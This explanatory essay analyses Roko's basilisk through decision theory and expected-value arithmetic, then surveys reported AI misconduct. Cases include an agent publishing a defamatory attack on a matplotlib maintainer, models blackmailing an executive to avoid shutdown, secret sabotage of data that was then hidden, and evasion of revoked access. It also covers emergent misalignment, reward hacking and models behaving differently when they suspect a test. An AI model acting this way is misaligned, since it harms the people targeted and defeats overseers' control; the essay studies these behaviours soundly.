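A causal reasoner who could see the million would still take the $1,000 as well. So would a follower of evidential decision theory, who picks whichever act would be the best news. Evidential reasoners cooperate with their copies and take one box in the ordinary puzzle, but once they can see the money, taking one box is no longer good news about what is inside. The predictor foresees that both reasoners would take the $1,000, so it leaves the other box empty.

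Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third theory, functional decision theory. An agent following it asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best results, including the output's effects wherever something runs or predicts that procedure. Such an agent takes only the second box even when both are transparent. The predictor expects this, so the agent gets the million. Under a closely related theory, the agent chooses a policy, a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation, and follows it whatever it observes.

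Roko's argument depends on an AI of this last type, one that chooses policies. He borrowed the idea from timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier version of these theories. Such an AI might punish people after it was too late to change what they did, because "punish those who didn't help" had looked like a good plan from the start. So the commenters' objection rules out punishment by a causal AI, but not by every AI.

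Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal reasoner has an incentive to rewrite itself to do well in problems of this kind, but only in those that begin after the rewrite, because it treats any earlier prediction as beyond its influence. People's failure to help create the AI necessarily comes before any rewrite, so a causal AI that improved itself would still see no point in punishing them. It might, however, become very good at keeping promises and carrying out threats from then on.

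### The argument in five premises

Roko's argument works only if all of the following premises are true. Each is followed by what seems to be the best objection and the best reply.

1. *A superintelligence will exist, and individual people can make it arrive sooner.* The novelist Charles Stross objected that an AI which develops by repeatedly improving itself would have only a distant connection to anyone alive now. Blaming people for its late arrival would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee him. But a tiny contribution can matter when the stakes are large. About 150,000 people die every day. If a benevolent AI could prevent all those deaths, bringing it forward by a single second would save one or two lives.

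2. *The AI wants to arrive sooner badly enough to hurt people for it.* Roko's AI was supposed to share humanity's values, and Yudkowsky answered that torture is contrary to those values. He put the probability of a friendly AI torturing people for not helping at about zero, and said that if a design seemed likely to do it he would build a different one. A defender of the argument can reply that an AI might add up costs and benefits more coldly than its makers and accept the torture of a few people to save many. An AI with alien goals might have no scruples at all, although in that case the donors would have paid for the wrong AI.

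3. *The AI can punish the people concerned.* If they have died, it would have to build simulations of them, and most of the information it would need no longer exists. Many people also wouldn't care much what happened to a copy. Some would, because they believe that an exact enough copy of a person is that person, a view Yudkowsky himself has defended. And if the AI arrives within the next few decades, most of its targets will still be alive and it won't have to simulate anybody.

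4. *People can predict whether the AI will punish them.* A person trying to work out the plans of a superintelligence is in roughly the position of an ant trying to work out the plans of a person. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. The defender can point out that the prediction doesn't have to be perfect, as the 90 per cent case shows. It does have to depend on what the AI will really do, however. Somebody whose fear comes from a forum post would be just as afraid if every future AI were harmless.

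5. *The AI will follow through.* Even an AI that chooses policies would like best to have people believe in the punishment and then save itself the trouble. The reply is that people who could predict the AI well would see that coming and stop believing, so the AI would have to be the kind that really does it. This is a good reply, but only if people can predict the AI well.

The weakest premise is that people living now can predict what the AI will do. The other premises are doubtful to varying degrees, but one can at least describe an AI that satisfies them. Nobody has described how a person living now could learn which policy a particular future superintelligence will follow, and a commitment to punish is pointless unless the people it is meant to influence can tell it from a bluff.

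### When the threat would pay

Suppose an AI that chooses policies has two to pick from. It can punish everyone who knew about it and did not help, or it can never punish anyone. Punishing is the better policy only if

(rise in the chance of helping) × (gain from help) > (chance of not helping under the threat) × (cost of punishing).

This inequality comes from comparing what the AI can expect from one person under each policy. If it never punishes, it expects the gain from help multiplied by the chance that the person helps anyway. If it punishes, the chance of help may be higher, but it has to use resources to punish the person whenever they still don't help. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the inequality.

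Suppose 1,000 people have heard of the AI, and 100 of them would help it without a threat, while 120 would help with one. To get the 20 extra helpers, the AI would have to punish the 880 people who still don't help. If punishing one person uses 1 unit of resources, that takes 880 units. If each person's help is worth 10 units, the extra help is worth 200 units, so the AI does better by never punishing. If each person's help is worth 100 units, the extra help is worth 2,000 units, so the AI does better by threatening and punishing. The break-even point is 44 units per helper.

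A superintelligence that cares nothing for human suffering could lose very little by punishing someone, so even a small increase in how much people help it might justify the punishment. A benevolent AI would also have to weigh the victims' suffering, which could be enormous if the punishment is torture. Roko's AI therefore has some of the weakest reasons to adopt this policy, since it would count the pain of all 880 people against the plan.

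In the inequality, the rise in helping is the difference that the AI's actual policy makes, which may be much smaller than the difference that fear makes. Suppose certainty of punishment would make people 20 percentage points more likely to help, but their guesses barely depend on what the AI will do. They give punishment a 31 per cent chance if the AI is going to punish and 30 per cent if it isn't. The AI's policy then raises the chance of helping by only 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 percentage points. About 84 per cent of people still don't help and would be punished, so one person's help would have to be worth around 420 times what the AI would lose by punishing one person. If people's guesses don't depend on what the AI will do at all, the rise is zero. Frightened people may still donate, but they would have donated even if the AI weren't going to punish anyone, so it has no reason to carry out the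 threat.

The rise is also zero for anyone who ignores threats. If such a person had a 10 per cent chance of helping without the threat, they have a 10 per cent chance with it. The left side of the inequality is 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the AI loses 0.9 units per person by adopting the punishing policy. Raising the value of help doesn't change this, because that value is multiplied by zero.

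The AI might not be able to tell who ignores threats. In the example with 1,000 people, perhaps 850 would ignore any threat and 50 could be frightened, of whom 20 give in. An AI that can't distinguish the two groups has to punish both or neither. If it could, it would threaten only the 50 and punish the 30 who held out. That would be worthwhile if the AI gained more than 1.5 times as much from one person's help as it lost by punishing one person. So an AI that understood people very well would be less dangerous to those who ignore threats and more dangerous to those who might yield. The people who might yield would still need to understand the AI.

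### Cooperating without giving in

Someone who can cooperate with a distant copy isn't necessarily open to blackmail by a distant AI, although Roko's reasoning suggests they are, since both depend on predicting someone who isn't there. Cooperation leaves each player better off than if they had ignored each other, whereas giving in to blackmail leaves a person worse off than if the blackmailer had never thought of them. That person would therefore rather be someone it is useless to threaten.

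Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a blackmailer who has a secret that would ruin both her and her victim. She writes a program that will publish the secret, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts her victim perfectly, and because she fears incriminating herself, she starts the program only if she foresees payment.

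A causal reasoner who receives the blackmailer's letter pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An evidential reasoner does the same. The blackmailer knows they will pay, so she sends them the letter. A functional reasoner would refuse to pay even after receiving the letter. The blackmailer knows this too, so she never starts the program and the functional reasoner loses nothing.

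The basilisk is conceivable because an AI could stick to a policy of punishment even after seeing how things turned out. In this example, the same ability protects the victim, because a person who reasons the same way can commit to not giving in. In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky proposed making every mutually beneficial trade with distant agents and ignoring every attempt at blackmail. He thought this was obviously right but conceded that nobody had yet proved it formally.

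### What decision theorists have not settled

Refusing is safe when the blackmailer predicts perfectly, but real blackmailers make mistakes. Suppose this one misjudges some fraction of her victims, sometimes threatening a person who won't pay and sometimes sparing one who would. A refuser then occasionally loses $1,000,000, while a payer usually loses $1,000. With these sums, refusing costs less on average only if she is wrong less than about once in 1,000 times. Above that rate, even an agent that chooses policies would do better to pay. "Never give in to threats" is therefore a good rule only under certain conditions.

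Functional decision theory is also incomplete. An agent that follows it has to work out what would happen if its own decision procedure gave a different answer from the one it gives, which is like working out what else would be true if 6 + 1 were 8. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that there was no fully satisfactory way to do this. Without one, nobody can calculate in general how such an AI would treat people who had failed to help it.

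Another difficulty is that both sides can commit themselves. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that look only at the consequences of their options and don't care whether somebody created those options through malice. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might yield, and cowards, because they yield to credible threats. Each has an incentive to commit first. If the AI commits to punishing before it considers whether people will refuse, and people commit to refusing before they consider whether the AI will punish, both sides may carry out their commitments and end up worse off.

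Yudkowsky has suggested a way to avoid such races. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing, and one insists on $6. The other, who thinks $5 is fair, accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person demanding $6 then gets a little under $5 on average, so they gain nothing from the demand, however early they committed to it. The drawback is that the two sometimes fail to agree and get nothing. At least one other participant in the debate is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory.

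Some researchers study these questions with programs that can read each other's code, which makes prediction as easy as possible. Such a program can follow the rule "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate", in the words of *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the first of these programs cooperated only with programs whose code exactly matched their own, while later ones cooperate whenever they can prove that the other will reciprocate. But the paper also cites a result by Kovarik and colleagues that agents who can simulate each other may end up worse off, because simulation makes new threats possible.

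Reading each other's code doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* includes a theorem that if neither player can gain by changing their action alone, the same is true of two programs that always take those actions. Two programs that always defect are therefore stable, even though they could have cooperated. Something similar holds for blackmail. If the AI never punishes and the person never helps, neither gains by changing alone. The same is true if the AI punishes refusal and the person gives in, as long as the punishment is worse than helping. Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how the two sides came to be the way they are.

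People who build AI agents today take a more practical approach than never giving in to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests language models that face threats on a user's behalf. In one setup, the instructions tell the model to give in to severe and credible threats, but to ignore bluffs, threats of trivial harm, and threats that nobody could carry out. The basilisk's threat would still not count as credible, because its target has no good evidence that anyone is making it.

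### Opponents, and people who are still alive

Roko's AI would punish people for not helping enough, and almost everybody fails to help. Among people who had heard the argument, it would punish a nurse who gave nothing to AI research and also a donor who gave 90 per cent of her spare income. It would exempt an opponent of AI who had never thought about these ideas. Some of AI's critics might even count as helpers, because Roko's AI would want people to reduce threats to human survival, and a campaigner who calls for a halt to superintelligence until it is safe could reasonably claim to be doing that.

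Someone could adapt the argument to opponents by replacing "help" with "stop obstructing". The same inequality would apply, but the numbers would probably be less favourable to the AI. People who campaign against AI after hearing that it may torture them have already shown that the threat has little effect on them. The threat may even increase opposition, since anyone who believed that an AI was going to torture people would have a strong reason to prevent its creation. The AI would then be using resources on a policy that reduced the help it received and made it more enemies.

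The case changes more if the AI already exists and the people it threatens are still alive. The AI can then announce the threat and punish someone publicly, so it no longer has to simulate people, and they don't have to guess its policy from nothing. This is ordinary deterrence, which makes sense to a causal reasoner.

Refusing to give in also offers less protection when other people are watching. Suppose the AI punishes one stubborn critic in front of 1,000 people, and each of them becomes 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. The AI gains about ten cooperators even if the critic never gives in. As with revenge, this is worth doing only if the AI still needs human cooperation.

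Even that AI would have little reason to punish people for what they did before it made its threat. If it did punish them, they would have less to lose by continuing to resist. To get them to stop, it would do better to announce an amnesty for everything they had done so far and punish only what they did next.

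## Have AI systems retaliated against people who stood in their way?

AI systems have attacked or threatened people who got in their way, at least once in public and many times in experiments. In most of these cases, the attack or threat could still have gained the system something, such as a reversed decision or a cancelled shutdown, so it looks more like coercion than revenge. The closest recorded case to a grudge is a chatbot's hostile rant about a journalist, but the chatbot took no action against him.

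### How to tell revenge from coercion

As with labour camps, the best clue to the motive is whether the harm continues after it stops being useful. A blackmailer who only wanted to change a politician's vote has no reason to publish her love letters after the vote, unless he hopes to blackmail other people. If he publishes them without any such plans, he wanted to hurt her.

We can apply the same test to an AI by checking whether it harms someone when the harm can no longer change the outcome or deter anyone. The result depends on what information the AI has, because an AI that wrongly treats a decision as open may keep trying to reverse it.

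Even harm that passes this test may come from role-play, or from a person telling the AI to do it. A language model learns to predict text, so if its prompt reads like the opening of a thriller, it may continue the way thrillers usually do. Harm from role-play should change when the story changes, and harm that a person ordered should stop when the order is withdrawn. A truly vengeful AI, of the kind that competitive training might produce, would go after its target in any story and without orders.

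### The agent that attacked a programmer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It had replaced one function with a faster one in three places. By its own measurements, this cut the operation's running time by 36 per cent, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the volunteers were struggling to review a surge of low-quality code written with AI, so the project required every contribution to involve a human who understood the code. He had also reserved this task for beginners. In a second post, he added that he had found the improvement himself and had spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn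 from it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published a 1,100-word attack on him on its own website. It called him prejudiced and speculated that AI made him doubt his own value, writing, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." It pointed out that he had made the same kind of improvement himself, presented invented details as facts, and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this". The agent then linked to the attack under the closed request, where the other maintainers would see it.

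The agent described all this in a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). The post has a section headed "Counterattack", and its list of lessons includes "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

Afterwards the agent apologised in the matplotlib discussion and in a new post. It kept submitting code to other projects, and the attack stayed online. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet took the agent's side, usually when the commenters had followed a link straight to the agent's website.

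### What the operator said

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. It switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it did.

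The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. They said they had mostly sent the agent short messages such as "respond how you want", and had answered only "you should act more professional" when it reported the complaints. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology, which said they were sorry "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh.

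The operator also published the agent's instructions, a page of plain English in a file named SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It contained instructions to have strong opinions, to champion free speech, not to stand down when right, and not to let "humans or AI" bully it. It also contained an instruction not to be an asshole, and no instruction to attack anyone.

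OpenClaw agents can edit these files themselves, and this one included an invitation to do so. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added, so the most combative parts of the agent's character may have come from a person or from the agent's own edits.

People disagree about how independently the agent acted. Shambaugh gives a 75 per cent chance that it wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was only pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's programmers share code, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The agent published the attack 8 hours into that period. The research and writing also came too fast for a person working by hand.

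That makes a human impostor unlikely, but the operator could have sent the agent a message during the eighth hour, and no outsider has seen a log of their messages. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* referred to an "alleged AI agent" and warned that people were overhyping such agents. It cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where many of the supposed agents were clearly people. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, however, concluded that the agent's own misaligned strategy was a more likely explanation than a malicious prompt.

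### Was it revenge?

Shambaugh is probably the closest real example to the victim in the labour-camp story. He kept an AI out of a piece of work, and it attacked him by name. But he is hardly an enemy of AI, since he had been trying out an AI coding tool and wrote that agents had a lot of potential to improve software.

When the agent attacked Shambaugh, the decision could still be reversed, since maintainers can reopen a closed request. The agent's list of next steps included watching whether he would respond or double down, and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind, and *Scheming in the wild* also treats it as a way to get the code accepted. That explanation fits most of the evidence, but it accounts for the insults less well, because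 calling Shambaugh insecure was unlikely to win him over. The agent also listed making the attack "a permanent public record" as something it had done, which sounds more like punishment, or like a warning to other maintainers.

The agent's behaviour after the pressure failed is better evidence. Another attack would have taken it a few minutes, but it apologised and, according to Shambaugh, attacked nobody else. An agent that wanted revenge would have had little reason to stop. But by then the operator had told it to behave more professionally, and the agent later mentioned an instruction not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. So a person may have been responsible for its restraint.

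Role-play could explain both the insults and the speed of the apology. The agent's file described a proud programmer who never backs down, and the internet is full of angry posts by programmers about rejected code. A model playing that character would write something similar, and would switch to a humbler character when told to. There is also a roughly one-in-five chance, by Shambaugh's estimate, that someone told the agent to insult him. The case shows that an agent can do personal harm to someone who blocks it, but it is weak evidence that the agent bore him ill will.

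### Blackmail in the laboratory

In the best-known experiments on this, Anthropic researchers in 2025 placed AI agents in a fictional company and gave them access to its email. In the main scenario, the agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that he is having an affair. Many models then wrote to him and threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

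The researchers tested 16 models. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme version, the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived".

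The AI threatened the executive because he was standing in its way, but the threat was part of a deal it offered him, which made sense only while he could still cancel the shutdown. His death would also have prevented the shutdown. The software developer Simon Willison reported that models from every company did harm in at least some cases when harm was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

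The researchers also varied the scenario to find out what caused the behaviour. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's plans was enough to produce it. When the researchers removed both, the models hardly ever misbehaved. Blackmail under these conditions is dangerous, but it isn't revenge for past opposition.

A later study examined the trade-off directly. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, made one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, choose between doing a specified harm to preserve a goal and refusing at the cost of the goal. They separately had it compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave every goal a score for importance and every harm a score for severity. A simple sum then explained over half of the variation in choices that they had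 held back from the calculation:

preference for harm ≈ constant + (*a* × importance of the goal) − (*b* × severity of the harm).

The minus sign is what we would expect from an agent that sees harm as a drawback but accepts it to get something else. An agent seeking revenge would want the victim to suffer, at least until the victim had suffered enough. However, the study covers only one model, and its scenarios gave that model no past wrong to avenge.

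### What later models do

Newer models do much better on the original tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and another about leaking company secrets, and found no harmful actions in 48 runs across four models. Even if the true rate were 6 per cent, 48 runs would produce no harmful actions about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't rule out occasional blackmail. Some of the blackmail runs also ended early because the model reached its text limit. The paper warns that developers now know these scenarios well, and calls for less public ones.

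According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic has reported a perfect score on its own version of the test for every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5. But a model can learn to pass one test without becoming safer in general. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios similar to the test, yet it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

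Some models still misbehave in less familiar scenarios. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 35 simulated office jobs, running each model 25 times on each job. While doing routine tasks, the agent could come across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down or change its objectives, and an opportunity to misbehave. The researchers then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which each misbehaved.

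| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

If this misbehaviour were retaliation, it should mostly disappear when nobody threatens the agent. Without a threat, Grok 4.20's misbehaviour barely fell and GPT-5.4 nano's rose slightly. These models seem to misbehave when they have an opportunity, whether or not they are threatened. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most likely to be reacting to threats, since adding a threat to an opportunity raised its rate of misbehaviour from 34.5 to 62.1 per cent. But self-protection would explain that rise just as well as revenge would. The misbehaviour also included deception and cheating on evaluations,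 which don't necessarily hurt the person behind the threat.

Lynch and colleagues searched for failures by adjusting simulations until something went wrong. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on an AI research project and objected to an experiment that would remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The project leader overruled it and restricted its right to post in the team's discussion channel. The model then secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, so that the experiment would appear to succeed but have no effect. It intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs of the simulation and hid the intervention in 11. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, it sabotaged the experiment but did not target the leader.

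In another of their simulations, GPT-5.5 discovered that a company founder was misleading his investors about money. In one run the researchers describe, it helped him for most of the transcript. In a different run, it passed the evidence to a lawyer and, after the founder told it to stop, warned the investors not to rely on his figures. This partly resembles revenge, because the AI acted against someone for his wrongdoing. But the warning had an obvious use, since the investors could still protect themselves.

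Some agents in real use have simply evaded restrictions people placed on them. *Scheming in the wild* lists one whose operator had revoked its access to the chat service Discord. The agent took over another agent's account and kept posting.

The most direct evidence about punishment comes from a version of the game that Fehr and Gächter used to study it in people. Players put tokens into a shared pot and can then pay to take tokens away from one another. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), human players contributed about twelve tokens more in the final round when punishment was available, while AI agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less, depending on the size of the model. Some of the agents punished the most generous player from the first round, before anyone had treated them badly, so they weren't taking revenge. It could be crude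 spite, but the agents may just have picked on whichever player stood out.

### Models that said AI should enslave people

In 2025, some language models said that AI should enslave humanity after researchers had trained them to write insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues describe training GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about AI, politics or violence.

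The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and about 6 per cent of the time on a broader set. The original GPT-4o almost never did so on the eight selected questions. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts about humans and AIs, the model sometimes answered that AIs were superior and should enslave humans. When they asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it began one answer by saying it would eliminate everyone who opposed it.

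That answer is very close to the claim about labour camps, but nobody had opposed the model, and the answer couldn't hurt anyone. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same flawed code, except that the users now said they needed it for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile, so the hostility seems to depend on what the examples implied about the assistant's character. Secretly giving people dangerous code is malicious, and the model apparently learned to be malicious in other ways too.

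Later work supports this. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside similar models, which they called a "toxic persona", that was strongest when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. They could make a model more or less hostile by strengthening or weakening the pattern. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

The effect can also appear when nobody deliberately writes malicious examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during training, and it went on to lie about its goals and sabotage AI safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though it cheated just as much. As with the security class,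 the behaviour had a different effect when it no longer implied that the model was a bad character.

So training that has nothing to do with domination can make a model inclined to dominate, or at least to talk about dominating. If such a model ever held real power, its opponents might well be in danger. But that would be because the model was playing a tyrant, and tyrants also hurt people who haven't wronged them.

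### Do stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

If models learn their character from their training text, stories about vengeful AI might help create one. This worry goes back at least to February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. A student, Marvin von Hagen, published the chatbot's confidential instructions. When he later asked what it thought of him, it called him a threat and said it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. That month, it also told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose wrote about the conversation, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot.

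Other chatbots later criticized Roose. In 2024 he reported that Llama 3, a model made by Meta, had answered a question about him with a long rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose". The remark is unusual because it passes the first part of the test: it couldn't undo what had happened to Bing's chatbot, and it served no other obvious purpose. But Llama 3 was a different company's product, and nothing had happened to it. The simplest explanation is that it had learned from articles that portrayed Roose as the man who brought down a chatbot, and wrote its answer from that chatbot's point of view.

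The technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models had blackmailed people. It concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and had not prepared them to act as agents. The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar scenario treats its instructions as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it has read about how AIs behave, much of which is science fiction.

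One piece of evidence that the model was playing a part comes from a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name should not affect an AI that was protecting itself or acting on a grudge, but it would affect a model playing a part, because safety training had taught it more about how Claude behaves than about other characters.

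The researchers also generated stories in which AIs behave well and trained models on them. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though the stories did not mention blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent with a larger training set that combined such stories with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The researchers expect more of this material to reduce the rate further.

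Anthropic has since blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues don't quite prove this, because they added good examples without removing the bad ones. Good examples could help even if the bad ones weren't the cause. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several small models from scratch, varying how much text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI was in each model's training data. More text about misaligned AI made the models more likely to choose misaligned actions, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent.

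Stories about hostile AI therefore seem to make models somewhat more hostile, but later training can outweigh them. Kutasov and colleagues got some of their best results by training Claude to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such advice cut the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Examples of an AI simply refusing to misbehave cut it only to 15 per cent, so explaining why an action was wrong worked much better than showing the right one.

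### When the model suspects a test

Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented situations, and models increasingly notice this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that behaves well under those conditions may be doing so because it suspects it is being tested.

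A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect results in either direction. In one version of the 2025 blackmail experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was in a test. The sabotage simulation by Lynch and colleagues shows no such pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test more often than any other model there, and was the only one that often sabotaged the experiment in secret. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 in which it did not, a difference too small to mean much.

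This problem is especially awkward for tests of revenge. The ideal experiment would let a model hurt someone who had already replaced it for good, with nobody watching. But a model that suspects a test has reason to think that somebody is watching and that its behaviour may affect what its developers do next, so from its point of view the outcome is still open.

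## Would a ruling AI have any use for labour camps?

A ruling AI would have an economic use for labour camps only if it still needed human workers and found it cheaper to force them than to pay them. Even then, it would choose prisoners for their strength or skills, whatever they had thought about AI. States have also used camps to isolate opponents and frighten everyone else, but an AI powerful enough to rule could usually do both without making anyone work.

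The Soviet Gulag is a better test case than the camps governments run today because historians have read its administrators' internal reports. "Gulag" was the acronym of the agency that ran the Soviet camps and now refers to the whole system.

### What the Soviet state got out of the Gulag

The Gulag held 2.5 million people at its peak in the early 1950s, about 2 per cent of the Soviet workforce, according to Paul Gregory's *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*. But it supplied around one in five construction workers and mined nearly all the country's gold and diamonds. Much of this work was in the far north and east, where free workers would have demanded very high pay. Planners hoped that prisoners would do it for bare subsistence, and that close supervision would make them as productive as free workers.

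Even under supervision, more than a quarter of prisoners on piecework missed their targets in 1951 and 1952, as Khlevnyuk found in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*. This would be stronger evidence with a comparable figure for free workers, but the interior ministry, which ran the camps, was also coming to prefer free workers. In January 1951 the minister asked permission to release 6,000 prisoners early and employ them as free workers at two hydroelectric projects, because too few people there could operate the machinery.

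*Coercion versus Motivation*, by Borodkin and Ertz, describes the same problem at Norilsk, an Arctic mining camp. Managers could cut the rations of prisoners who fell behind, but hunger then made them too weak to catch up. Shortening sentences for good work was a strong incentive, but it meant the camps lost their best workers first. In 1950 the government introduced wages for most prisoners, and a 1952 inspection report credited them with raising productivity at Norilsk. The ministry had a reason to praise wages because it had lobbied for them, but it probably wouldn't have done so if force had been working.

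Force is especially bad at getting people to share ideas. In 1942 an engineer imprisoned at Norilsk proposed an improvement worth 185,100 roubles, for which he received 100 roubles and better meals.

The prisoners' work was often wasted as well. The state used 140,000 of them to build a canal between the White Sea and the Baltic, and in 1950 the canal carried only a fifth of its capacity. Khlevnyuk argues that having so many prisoners available tempted officials to start projects that nobody had properly costed.

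The camps grew anyway because the state was arresting people for political reasons and then had to do something with them. Between August 1937 and November 1938 it executed almost 700,000 people, including many able-bodied men with skills the camps badly needed. A government that mainly wanted workers would not have shot these men. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) quotes the economic historian Valery Lazarev, who called the use of prison labour "simply a by-product of the main political purpose".

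Because camps would be a poor investment for an AI, it would need some reason other than their labour to lock people up. This doesn't prove that it would never build them, since Stalin's camps were a poor investment too.

### The energy in a day's work

At its simplest, physical labour is a supply of energy. Someone who can sustain 75 watts for eight hours delivers

75 watts × 8 hours = 600 watt-hours = 0.6 kilowatt-hours.

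A person who does 0.6 kilowatt-hours of physical work a day eats 2,000 to 3,000 kilocalories of food, or roughly 2.3 to 3.5 kilowatt-hours, so only between a sixth and a quarter of the food's energy becomes work. If electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the day's work is worth 9 cents. A one-kilowatt solar panel in full sun would supply the same energy in 36 minutes, without guards or housing.

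This rules out camps where people turn cranks, but it has little bearing on most other jobs. A plumber who fixes a pump supplies almost no energy. She is useful because she can work out what is wrong and get her hands into an awkward space. The digging and tree-felling of the Gulag relied more on muscle, but machines were taking over even there. Between 1946 and 1952 the mechanised share of the ministry's earth-moving rose from 52 to 88 per cent.

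### Would human work be worth the upkeep?

An AI that was better than people at everything might still gain by leaving some work to them. This follows from comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is more productive at every task.

Suppose a robot can make 12 machine parts or pick 6 baskets of fruit in an hour, while a person can make 1 part or pick 2 baskets. The robot is better at both jobs. But if the person spends an hour picking fruit, that saves the robot 20 minutes, enough to make 4 parts. The person could have made only 1 part in that hour, so the AI gets more by having the person pick fruit.

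Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), but points out that it assumes the workers will continue to exist. Horses lost their jobs when cars arrived because their work was not always worth the hay they ate.

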